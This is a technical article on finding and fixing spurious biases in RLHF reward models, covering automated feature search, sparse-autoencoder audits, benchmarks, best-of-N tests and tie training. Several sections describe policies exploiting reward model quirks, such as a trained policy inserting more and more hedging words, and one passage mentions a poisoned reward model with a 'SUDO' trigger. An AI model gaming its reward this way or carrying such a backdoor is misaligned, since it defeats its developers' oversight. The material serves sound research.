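A counterfactual test only works on a feature that somebody has thought to change. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose features and then tested the proposals. They found that a leading reward model prefers three spaces between words on some topics, which few people would have thought to check.

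### Proposing and testing features

The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or training data. Wang and colleagues chose 20 topics, such as politics and how-to guides, and had language models write user prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a preference may exist in one but not another. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model they studied, adding a list changed the score by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts but by 2.30 points on how-to prompts.

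To start the search, six open language models answer the prompts and the reward model scores their answers. Another language model is then given several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and suggests features that might explain the differences in score. The researchers reverse these scores first, so the answers that the reward model scored highest look like the worst, which encourages the language model to look for faults in them.

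Next, a language model rewrites responses to add each proposed feature, changing as little else as possible. In principle a second rewrite would remove the feature, but most responses lack it to begin with, so the original serves as the version without it. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. For a feature A, this gives two measures:

R(A) = average of [r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A)]

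J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

The feature counts as a bias if the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) and the judge does not (J(A) < 0.5).

The search then drops the weakest candidates on each measure and keeps those with the best combinations of high R and low J. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats. Over five rounds, the search tests 320 candidates per topic. The triple-space feature came from this line of candidates:

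| Candidate feature | R | J |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

This line of features began with a typo in one sampled response. The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that immediately discarded every feature with a negative R would not have reached the spaces by this path. Testing 320 candidates in one round also gave worse results than testing them over five rounds, although the researchers ran each version only once.

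### The statistical filter

With so many candidates, some will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies. They kept a feature only if the reward model's preference for it and the judge's preference against it were both statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the feature had no effect. They then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't object to, leaving 17 candidates from seven topics.

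A final test used a third set of prompts. Each candidate had three p-values for the reward model, one per rewriter, and three for the judge. The researchers doubled the second-smallest value in each group of three, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01. Values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would pass, because 0.0002 × 2 × 17 is 0.0068. The effect therefore had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters.

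Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows four of them, followed by one that failed:

| Topic | Added feature | Change in score | Judge prefers version with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously from interactions | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
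| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

"Hope this helps!" failed only because the judge showed no preference for or against it. It is still the kind of spurious feature that a synthetic generator could easily introduce. A developer looking for such phrases should also keep candidates with J close to 0.5.

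The effect of triple spaces on the score depended heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.37 points on conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 on workplace emails. The average effect across all 20 topics was only about 0.07 points, so a search that mixed the topics would probably have missed it.

In one example of an uncited quotation, the original response said it could not verify whether a video game update had added a feature, and the rewrite added an invented statement from the game's developer. These quotations led the researchers to write a more general feature by hand: specific, plausible but false details about the made-up event. Such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time.

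Some other results are harder to interpret. Comparing an original with a single rewrite leaves in the side effects that RATE's double rewriting is meant to cancel, and using three rewriters doesn't help if all three make the same unrequested changes. Length is another possible cause. In one example, adding advice about distress lengthened a five-word refusal to 18 words, and the new answer may have scored higher only because it was less curt. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would test this. It is also debatable whether such advice makes an answer worse.

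### What this search can miss

Wang and colleagues planted biases to estimate how many the search misses. The planted features were section headers, lists and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They used one reward model as both the model being tested and the judge. When a feature was present, they added a fixed bonus to the tested model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both scores.

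This experiment tested only the first step, in which a language model proposes features from scored responses. The model often proposed the planted feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Recall, the share of trials in which it did so, was highest when many responses had the feature and many lacked it. Each recall rate came from only ten trials, so an observed rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

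The success with weak signals may be less encouraging than it seems, because openings, headers and lists are well-known features that a language model might suggest regardless of the scores. Triple spaces appeared in none of the original responses, and the search found them only by varying earlier candidates. The planted-bias test did not measure how well this variation step works.

The search can also miss a bias that the AI judge shares. In the earlier comparison, AI judges preferred sycophantic answers much more often than people did. If a sycophantic feature raised both the reward score and the judge's preference, its J would be above 0.5 and the search would discard it. The risk is greater for a reward model whose training labels came partly from language models, as Skywork's did. Checking the finalists by hand removes false alarms but doesn't recover features that the search has already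 discarded.

The search also does not show where a bias came from. The Skywork model's bias towards triple spaces may have come from synthetic pairs, human-labelled pairs or the language model it started from. Wang and colleagues did not trace any of the ten biases to training data.

### Searching the reward model's internal features

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts that overlap in a reward model's internal vector. Unlike the VAE in LENS, which compresses its input, it expands the vector into a much longer list in which most entries are zero:

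z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the internal vector, z is the list of features, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active features' sizes, so the network does best when it describes each text with few features. Ideally, one feature is active for apologies and another for lists, and a researcher can identify them by reading the texts that activate them most.

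*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies this tool to four reward models, including the one with the triple-space preference. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and changed them until the ranking reversed. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassuring statement to the worse one. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish the changed pairs from the originals.

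For the Skywork model on a harmlessness dataset, the classifier recognised paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy from the sparse features and 50.9% from the raw internal vectors. For pairs with added statements, the accuracies were 93.9% and 68.9%. But the sparse features may partly reflect GPT-4o's rewriting of the text, whether or not the rewriting affected the score.

Suppressing features tests more directly whether they affect the score. When the researchers suppressed the features that the changes had activated most, the reward model again correctly ranked 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs and 25.2% of the pairs with added statements, but it also began to misrank about 15% of the original pairs. Recognising a changed text was evidently much easier than isolating the features that reversed the ranking.

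These experiments also started from changes that the researchers had chosen. Similarly, *SteerRM* (2026) finds format features by comparing responses written in different formats, and *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* is more open-ended because it looks for whichever features most raise or lower the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable features of this kind, but had less success than with their text-based search.

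### Searching the dataset

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply a sparse autoencoder to the preference data instead of the reward model. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's, so the autoencoder learns how the two responses in a pair differ. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature is strong, and another checks the description against 300 other pairs.

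The researchers then test whether each feature predicts the label:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the feature, βⱼ is its weight, and ℓ is the difference in word count, included so that the effect of length isn't attributed to other features. This is the earlier logistic regression with a constant term added and with features learned from the data instead of chosen in advance.

The method finds features without using the labels, so it can also reveal a lack of variety before anyone pays for labels. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the two responses in a pair often differed in tone or in whether they answered at all. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, the responses differed more in content.

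Across seven datasets, predicting labels from the features gave about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a trained reward model achieved. Some of what the features missed could be spurious too. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they objected because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could wrongly extend the penalty to questions about the environment.

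The method can also identify the pairs behind a pattern. In data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its accuracy on the other questions barely changed. This is good evidence that those labels affected the reward model. However, reversing them also added evidence in favour of refusals, so deleting the pairs might have helped less.

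*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text datasets, gave similar results on RewardBench 2 itself. On the safety questions, the odds that a response was the correct choice were up to 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so the refusal may be a core feature while the apology is spurious, but one can't separate the two using the label alone.

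### What each search can see

Testing a reward model on rewritten text can reveal preferences that a search of the training data can't, such as a preference for triple spaces when no training pair contains them. It can also reveal preferences that came from the starting model.

Searching the dataset can find a problem before anyone trains a reward model, and it shows which pairs are responsible. But it doesn't show whether a particular reward model will learn the pattern. It can also miss differences that the embeddings represent poorly, which is partly why Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers.

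A search inside the reward model can detect a signal that nobody would think to propose. One reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* was trained on poisoned data that taught it to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained "SUDO". A classifier using sparse features identified the affected pairs with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% using raw vectors. The method of Movva and colleagues would probably miss this trigger, because it compares only the responses and the trigger is in the prompt. However, the classifier was trained on examples containing the trigger, so the result does not show that it could find an unknown one.

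Two other methods use the reward model's scores to guide the search. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another. It tests each explanation by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, then trains the language model to favour explanations that pass both tests. From 50 pairs, it identified six candidate biases in one reward model, including a preference for answers that repeat details from the user's question. The explanations still need checking, because those from the best version passed both tests only 48.4% of the time for another reward model.

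Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for individual mistakes by the reward model. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy that usually writes good responses and, at each step, choose from its likeliest next tokens one that lowers the score. To find bad responses that score too high, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score. Adding these failures to the training data improved robustness to changes such as misspellings and padding by an average of 35% to 45%. Pathmanathan and Huang note that the method doesn't explain the failures it finds. A developer could ask a language model what the failures have in common, and its answers would be new candidates for the rewriting test.

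### Linking a bias to synthetic pairs

To find out whether synthetic pairs caused a bias, a developer would have to retrain the reward model with and without them. Both versions should start from the same language model and use the same number of pairs, since removing data can change a reward model in other ways. The developer could keep the number equal by replacing the synthetic pairs with human-written, human-labelled pairs on the same prompts. If the bias then disappeared, the synthetic pairs would be the likely cause. If it remained, the human data or the starting model could have produced it.

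Further versions could separate the possible causes:

| Change to the synthetic pairs | Likely cause if the bias disappears |
|---|---|
| Keep the responses but have people label them | The AI judge's labels |
| Keep the AI judge but have an unrelated model write the responses | The original writer's style |
| Keep the pairs but change the starting model | The original starting model |

The developer should train each version, including the one with all the original data, several times with different random seeds. A search selects features with unusually large measured effects, and some of that size may be due to chance or specific to one training run. The effect could therefore shrink on retraining even if the data stayed the same. Different reward models may also score on different scales, so comparing how often each version prefers the response with the feature would be safer than comparing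 R directly.

The developer could start with the preferences for particular models' writing styles that Fein and colleagues found, because the responses in a synthetic dataset often come from only one or two models. After retraining, the developer should repeat the open-ended search, since the replacement pairs could introduce a different bias that the original test would not measure.

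## Would benchmark scores or the finished language model reveal the problem?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out from training. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training pairs. It can miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature, because the held-out pairs come from the same process and the feature predicts their labels too.

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 80% of better responses and 20% of worse ones, independently, in both the training and the test data. One reward model ignores the phrase and ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Another judges quality just as well but also favours the phrase. Their accuracy might look like this:

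| Where the phrase appears | Share of test pairs | Accuracy if the model ignores the phrase | Accuracy if it favours the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response only | 64% | 75% | 95% |
| Both responses | 16% | 75% | 75% |
| Neither response | 16% | 75% | 75% |
| Worse response only | 4% | 75% | 38% |
| All pairs | 100% | 75% | 86% |

A developer who chose the higher-scoring model would choose the one with the shortcut. If the four cells were equally common, the model with the shortcut would score 71% and the other would still score 75%. But only about 40 of the 1,000 test pairs are in the cell that exposes the shortcut. Reporting accuracy for each cell would reveal the shortcut, provided the developer already suspects the phrase.

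### Four benchmarks

A public benchmark uses pairs from elsewhere, but those pairs can contain their own shortcut. In the maths pairs of the original RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. All of these pairs therefore fall into the first cell of the table. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

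The swap is one of 28 changes in the benchmark. Others add quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation, paraphrase the text, introduce typos or rename the variables in a program. The changes to the prompts and responses are meant to preserve the correct ranking. Of seven leading reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A drop in accuracy shows that a ranking was fragile, but it doesn't always show which feature the reward model relied on. Most of these changes could also fail to reveal a preference for length, since the longer response usually stays longer.

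*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes the missing combinations of correctness and style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and a wrong response. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

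| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on older Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The first model had the best average in the 2024 results but did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the correct response was plainer. The last two rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a project on removing biases from reward models. The newer Skywork model still has a 22-point gap between easy and hard comparisons, about half that of its predecessor. The Gemma model has a gap of 45 points, so style bias is still easy to reproduce with older preference data.

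In RM-Bench, correct and wrong responses differ somewhat in length even when their styles match. In the chat category, detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong. A preference for longer responses could therefore lower the normal score as well as the hard one.

*RewardBench 2* varies the task instead of the style. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. In five categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct response from four. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gaps among correct answers should be smaller than those between correct and wrong answers.

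The benchmark defines which answers are correct but does not match the correct and incorrect responses for style. Its average score also hides large differences between categories. The leading model in the original results scored 98.4% at recognising off-topic answers and 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u.

### The objection to planted errors

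Part of that difference may come from how the wrong answers arose. The off-topic answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, whereas the answers that break a precise instruction are ordinary attempts. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that benchmarks that force errors by perturbing a good answer or modifying the prompt bias what the errors look like and where they occur, so the pairs don't resemble the responses that a reward model scores during training.

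A reward model could recognise the planted errors in the POVID dataset without seeing the images, which shows how serious this can be. The objection also applies to the chat category of RM-Bench, where a special prompt made GPT-4o insert factual errors. It applies less to mathematics and code, where the wrong answers are mistakes GPT-4o made on its own, although the concise and plain-text versions are still rewrites.

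Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark proposed by Frick and colleagues, has two parts, neither of which uses planted errors. The first has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) on responses from 20 language models. The second has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all written by the same model, and a program or answer key determines which are correct. Correctness therefore varies naturally while the prompt and model stay the same. Neither part isolates a feature, so PPE can show that a reward model chooses badly but not why.

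*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an online post by Frick, Li and colleagues, compares reward models with a simple baseline that scores responses by length. On hard prompts, the baseline agreed with 59.8% of votes and the best reward model with 66.6%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, agreed with 59.3%, so on votes alone it would have looked no better than the length baseline. On questions with verifiable answers, Nemotron scored 61% and the baseline 46%.

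### Current standings

*Skill-RM* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1% on *RewardBench 2* and 92.8% on RM-Bench. Skill-RM, a method that gives a language model instructions for judging, scores 85.0% and 91.5% with a 27-billion-parameter model. Models with scores this high are unlikely to have a strong preference for length or Markdown on the benchmarks' prompts. Yet the Skywork model prefers triple spaces between words on some topics, and neither benchmark varies this feature.

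The benchmarks also rank reward models differently. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for many models on several benchmarks. Starling-RM-34B scored 12.6 points lower than Eurus-RM-7b on *RewardBench 2* but 3.2 points higher on PPE's human votes.

### Best-of-N as a stress test

Benchmarks contain responses that somebody else has chosen. In best-of-N, the reward model makes the choice, and with many samples it has more chances to find a response that it badly overrates. If 2% of a policy's responses carry a marker that the reward model favours, like the oddity in the West-of-N example, the chance that at least one of N responses carries it is

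1 − 0.98^N

To see the effect on quality, suppose that quality follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and does not depend on the marker. The reward model judges quality perfectly except that it ranks every marked response above every unmarked one. The selected response then has the following average quality:

| N | Chance that a marked response is present | Average quality without the bias | Average quality with the bias |
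|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 73% | 2.34 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 99% | 2.83 | 1.11 |

At N = 4 the bias hardly matters, but at N = 64 it removes more than half of the benefit. Quality rises slightly at N = 256 because about five responses contain the marker and the reward model picks the best of them. With a smaller bonus for the marker, the marked responses would be chosen less often and the damage would appear only at larger N.

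Held-out accuracy would barely register this fault, because only about 2% of random pairs have the marker on the worse response alone.

Frick and colleagues use the same idea in the verifiable part of PPE. They plot how often the selected response is correct as the number of samples grows from 1 to 32. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of samples grew. The peak of such a curve can be fairly high even when the curve later falls, so they also report the curve's value at 32 samples.

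A good result with best-of-N doesn't guarantee a good result from training, because training can make a rare feature common. In *RewardBench 2*, for example, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each model chose the best of 16 responses. But in PPO training, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies if they shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models improved the policy little because they had started from a different language model than the policy had.

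Frick and colleagues ran a similar test with human voters. They used nine popular reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model before DPO, at 1172 to 1176 against 1178. The margins of error were about 10 points, so these policies may not be worse, but there is no sign that DPO helped them. The reward models ranked higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce lower-rated policies.

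PPE's own scores predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

### When the evaluator shares the bias

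Researchers often use a gold reward model or an AI judge to detect a decline in quality. Either method works only if the model or judge does not share the fault being tested for.

In the earlier example with N = 64, suppose the gold reward model also adds a 2-point bonus to responses with the marker. The biased reward model selects responses with an average quality of 0.90, and 73% of them carry the marker, so their average gold score is about 0.90 + 0.73 × 2, or 2.4. An unbiased reward model selects responses with an average quality of 2.34, and 2% of them carry the marker, so their average gold score is also about 2.4. With a larger bonus, the biased model's selections would score higher.

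Shared bias is plausible because reward models often learn from overlapping data or start from the same language models. This possibility also limits what LENS's gold scores can show. Using several evaluators helps only if their biases differ, and two models trained on the same AI judge's labels may well agree because both learned the judge's biases.

Researchers can sometimes control for a known bias. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, used it to choose the best of 64 responses, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct compare its choices with those of an ordinary reward model. Because AI judges often favour longer text, they repeated the comparison with stricter controls for length and reached the same conclusion. This makes length an unlikely explanation for the result, but does not rule out other features that the judge and the reward model might both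 favour.

Human voters can share a bias too, as the length baseline's score suggests. Frick and colleagues also compared PPE with ratings adjusted for response style. The correlations for PPE's human votes fell slightly, while those for verifiable correctness did not change. Some of the votes' predictive power therefore seems to have come from style preferences that both groups of voters shared.

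People are a more useful check when they have the time and means to verify an answer, and when they can report that two answers are equally good. Programs and answer keys are better still for the questions they cover, since a stock phrase can't make a wrong sum correct. But they don't measure whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read, so a policy could pass these checks while opening every answer with the same compliment. Counting how often the suspected feature appears in the policy's responses before and after training would reveal this without having to judge their quality.

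### A policy trained on a known bias

In *Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026), Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues combine these two checks. In their experiment, reward models learn a useful preference and a spurious one in known proportions. The useful preference is for responses that follow precise instructions, and a program can verify whether they do. The spurious one is for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe", and against strong words such as "very" and "absolutely".

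They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorted them into four groups:

| | Confident language | Hedged language |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions | A | C |
| Fails to follow them | B | D |

In pairs that teach the useful preference, the responses are both hedged or both unhedged, and only correctness differs. In pairs that teach the spurious preference, the responses are both correct or both incorrect, and the hedged one is chosen. One training set had 90% useful pairs and 10% spurious ones, and the other had 80% and 20%. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each set, then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

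In this design, hedging never makes a wrong answer the chosen one. Even so, correctness rose early in training and then declined. With 20% spurious pairs, the policy used more and more hedging words, which hurt its performance on the task. With 10%, correctness still declined, though without such obvious overuse. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to leave. After 32 training steps, the policy answered that it was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it inserted "possibly" throughout a longer and less coherent answer.

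The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), probably contributed to this. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Once every response to a prompt follows the instructions, the scores may differ mainly because of hedging, and dividing by the spread turns even a small difference into a strong training signal.

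Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity, meaning that the reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. Ordinary accuracy can't detect it because one response in each of the usual test pairs is always better. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, an early Skywork reward model scored the answer Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It scored Jack Sock, who did not, at −18.8, above Farah.

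### Grouping similar scores

The proposed remedy treats small differences in score as ties. It runs the reward model four times on each response with a few of its internal connections switched off at random, a technique called dropout, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups responses i and j only if

P(|rᵢ − rⱼ| < Δ) > p*

Here Δ is the largest difference that counts as negligible, and p* is the required confidence. Every pair of responses in a group must meet this condition. The groups then receive whole-number rewards in order of their average scores. If a hedged response and a confident one fall into the same group, hedging brings no extra reward.

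In the hedging experiment, this let the policy hedge a little more while largely preserving its task performance. With 20% spurious pairs, the riddle's answer stopped changing after step 64 and remained readable. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% spurious pairs but failed badly with 20%.

Grouping can also erase real differences in quality. On the Ties questions from *RewardBench 2*, Viswanathan and colleagues measured how often a reward model treated equally good answers as equal and how often it ranked a correct answer clearly above a wrong one. For the GRM model, grouping raised the first rate from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered the second from 97.0% to 82.6%. Both changes were smaller for the early Skywork model. Grouping would also fail to remove a spurious bonus much larger than Δ.

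The researchers then trained policies with four existing reward models, each at two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and scored them on three tests of mathematics and instruction-following. Grouping improved the score by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they found no significant harm in the other 14. But with only three runs per setting, a serious failure can count as an insignificant change. In one setting with a newer Skywork model, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping because one of the three runs collapsed into answering the wrong question. Viswanathan and colleagues note that this failure also occurred without grouping. All of these experiments used GRPO and a single starting model, so grouping might help less with other policies or training algorithms.

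### Matching the test to the fault

| Evaluation | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same source | Memorisation of the training pairs | A shortcut that also works on the held-out pairs |
| *RewardBench 2* | Weak skills and uneven scores for equally correct answers | A preference for a style that its correct answers share |
| RM-Bench | A preference for length or Markdown over correctness | Any other feature, such as triple spaces |
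| reWordBench | Rankings that depend on exact wording or answer format | A bias that its changes leave intact |
| PPE | Bad choices among ordinary responses | The feature responsible, or a bias that voters share |
| Best-of-N with a reliable measure of quality | Rare responses that the reward model badly overrates | Features that the policy doesn't yet produce |
| Gold reward model or AI judge | Faults that it doesn't share | Faults that it does share |
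| Trained policy with verifiable tasks and feature counts | Lost correctness and growth of a suspected feature | Unsuspected changes that don't affect correctness |

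## Can added pairs remove a spurious feature without creating another?

Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not change the weight a reward model gives a spurious feature, but adding pairs of a different kind can lower it. Developers usually make those pairs by having a language model write or rewrite responses. Many spurious features enter the data this way, so the added pairs may introduce a new one. They may also lower the original feature's weight so far that the reward model penalizes the feature instead of rewarding it.

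### Ties that differ only in the marker

Moya and colleagues developed tie training, which suits cases where the developer already knows which feature to remove. The developer takes a response, changes only that feature, and trains the reward model to treat both versions as equally good. For the egg question, one version could read "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water," and the other could add "Great question!" at the start.

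The Bradley-Terry loss has no separate label for a tie, so each version counts as the chosen one half the time. With g as the gap between the two scores, the average loss is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

This is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and it rises equally fast whichever version scores higher.

In the earlier 200-pair example, the marked response won 150 comparisons and the fitted weight on the marker was 1.10. Each added tie counts as half a win for the marked response and half for the unmarked one. After 200 ties, the marked response has 250 wins out of 400, so the weight falls to log(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51. A thousand ties would bring it to 0.17. The weight never reaches zero, because the marked response keeps its 100-win lead from the original pairs.

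Ties also shrink a weight that has the wrong sign. In the leakage example, correctness had a weight of 1 and a harmless marker had a weight of −1. Adding one tie for every original pair moves the marker's weight to −0.44, while the weight on correctness drops only to 0.89.

All of this assumes the two versions are equally good. An exact edit, such as deleting a stock phrase, nearly ensures this, but a rewrite may drop a detail. Suppose a reward model has learned a weight of 1 on correctness from 200 pairs, and the developer adds 100 pairs labeled as ties in which one version is actually more correct by one unit. These false ties lower the weight on correctness to 0.64.

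A feature that is harmless in one answer can also be useful in another. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred the structured version of an answer about nine times in ten. Labeling the two versions a tie would therefore be wrong for most of the questions, even if the rewriting were perfect.

### Choosing which ties to add

A method by Kim, Oh and Lee makes counterfactual pairs that target only length. According to Moya and colleagues, its drawback is that many tie-like pairs remain even after filtering, and training on them takes time. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), they ask whether a smaller, well-chosen set would work as well.

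Ties differ in value because a tie teaches nothing if the reward model already scores both versions equally. For a linear reward model, each tie changes the weights in proportion to

½ tanh(g/2) · d

where d is the difference in spurious features. The factor in front of d is 0.025 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.38 for a gap of 2, so a tie with the larger gap has about 15 times the effect.

The method first trains a model on only the ordinary pairs and uses it to score a pool of candidate ties. One selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Reliance here means the average squared contribution of those features to the score gap. The estimate accounts for how the other weights would readjust, and it predicts that some ties would increase reliance. In the log-linear experiments, it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 99.8% of ties.

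That rule needs gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature, both of which take a lot of computation for a large model. A rule that needs less computation picks the ties with the largest score gaps. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the gaps alone does better on average, if the differences between tied responses follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the original pairs.

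They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using DPO and test pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. In the hotel task, accuracy was 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with the 500 that had the largest gaps. In the same task, 300 ties with large gaps gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. Another task used answers about safety with emojis added, usually more of them to the safe answer. Accuracy there was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with those that had the largest gaps.

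These ties were nearly perfect because a program replaced the hotel's irrelevant fields or deleted the emojis. If some ties are false because the edit damaged the answer, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps could select mostly false ties. Suppose a pool has 950 real ties, whose gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 50 false ones, whose gaps average 2.0 with the same spread. About 45 pairs will have a gap larger than 1.5, and 42 of those will be false. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties, which matters more when pairs are chosen for their large gaps.

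### Labelling the marked response as worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a stronger correction than ties. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response had the feature they wanted to discourage, then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and left the chosen response unchanged. If the feature was jargon, for example, the chosen answer to a question about exercise might say plainly that exercise keeps blood pressure healthy, while the rewritten rejected answer might make a similar point with "hemodynamic homeostasis". They fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

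On average, miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the features differed:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | Down 17.1 points |
| Length | Down 3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Up 3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | Up 4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The average difference in skew between reward models and people also halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

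Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models chose the sycophantic version less often than people did and the structured version about as often, so penalising these features moved the models' choices further from people's. With only 100 test pairs per feature, increases of this size could also be due to chance.

The 200-pair example shows why overcorrection is likely with such pairs. The table compares adding ties with adding pairs in which the marked response always loses, again assuming that the reward model sees no difference in quality:

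| Pairs added | Weight on marker with ties | Weight on marker when the marked response always loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
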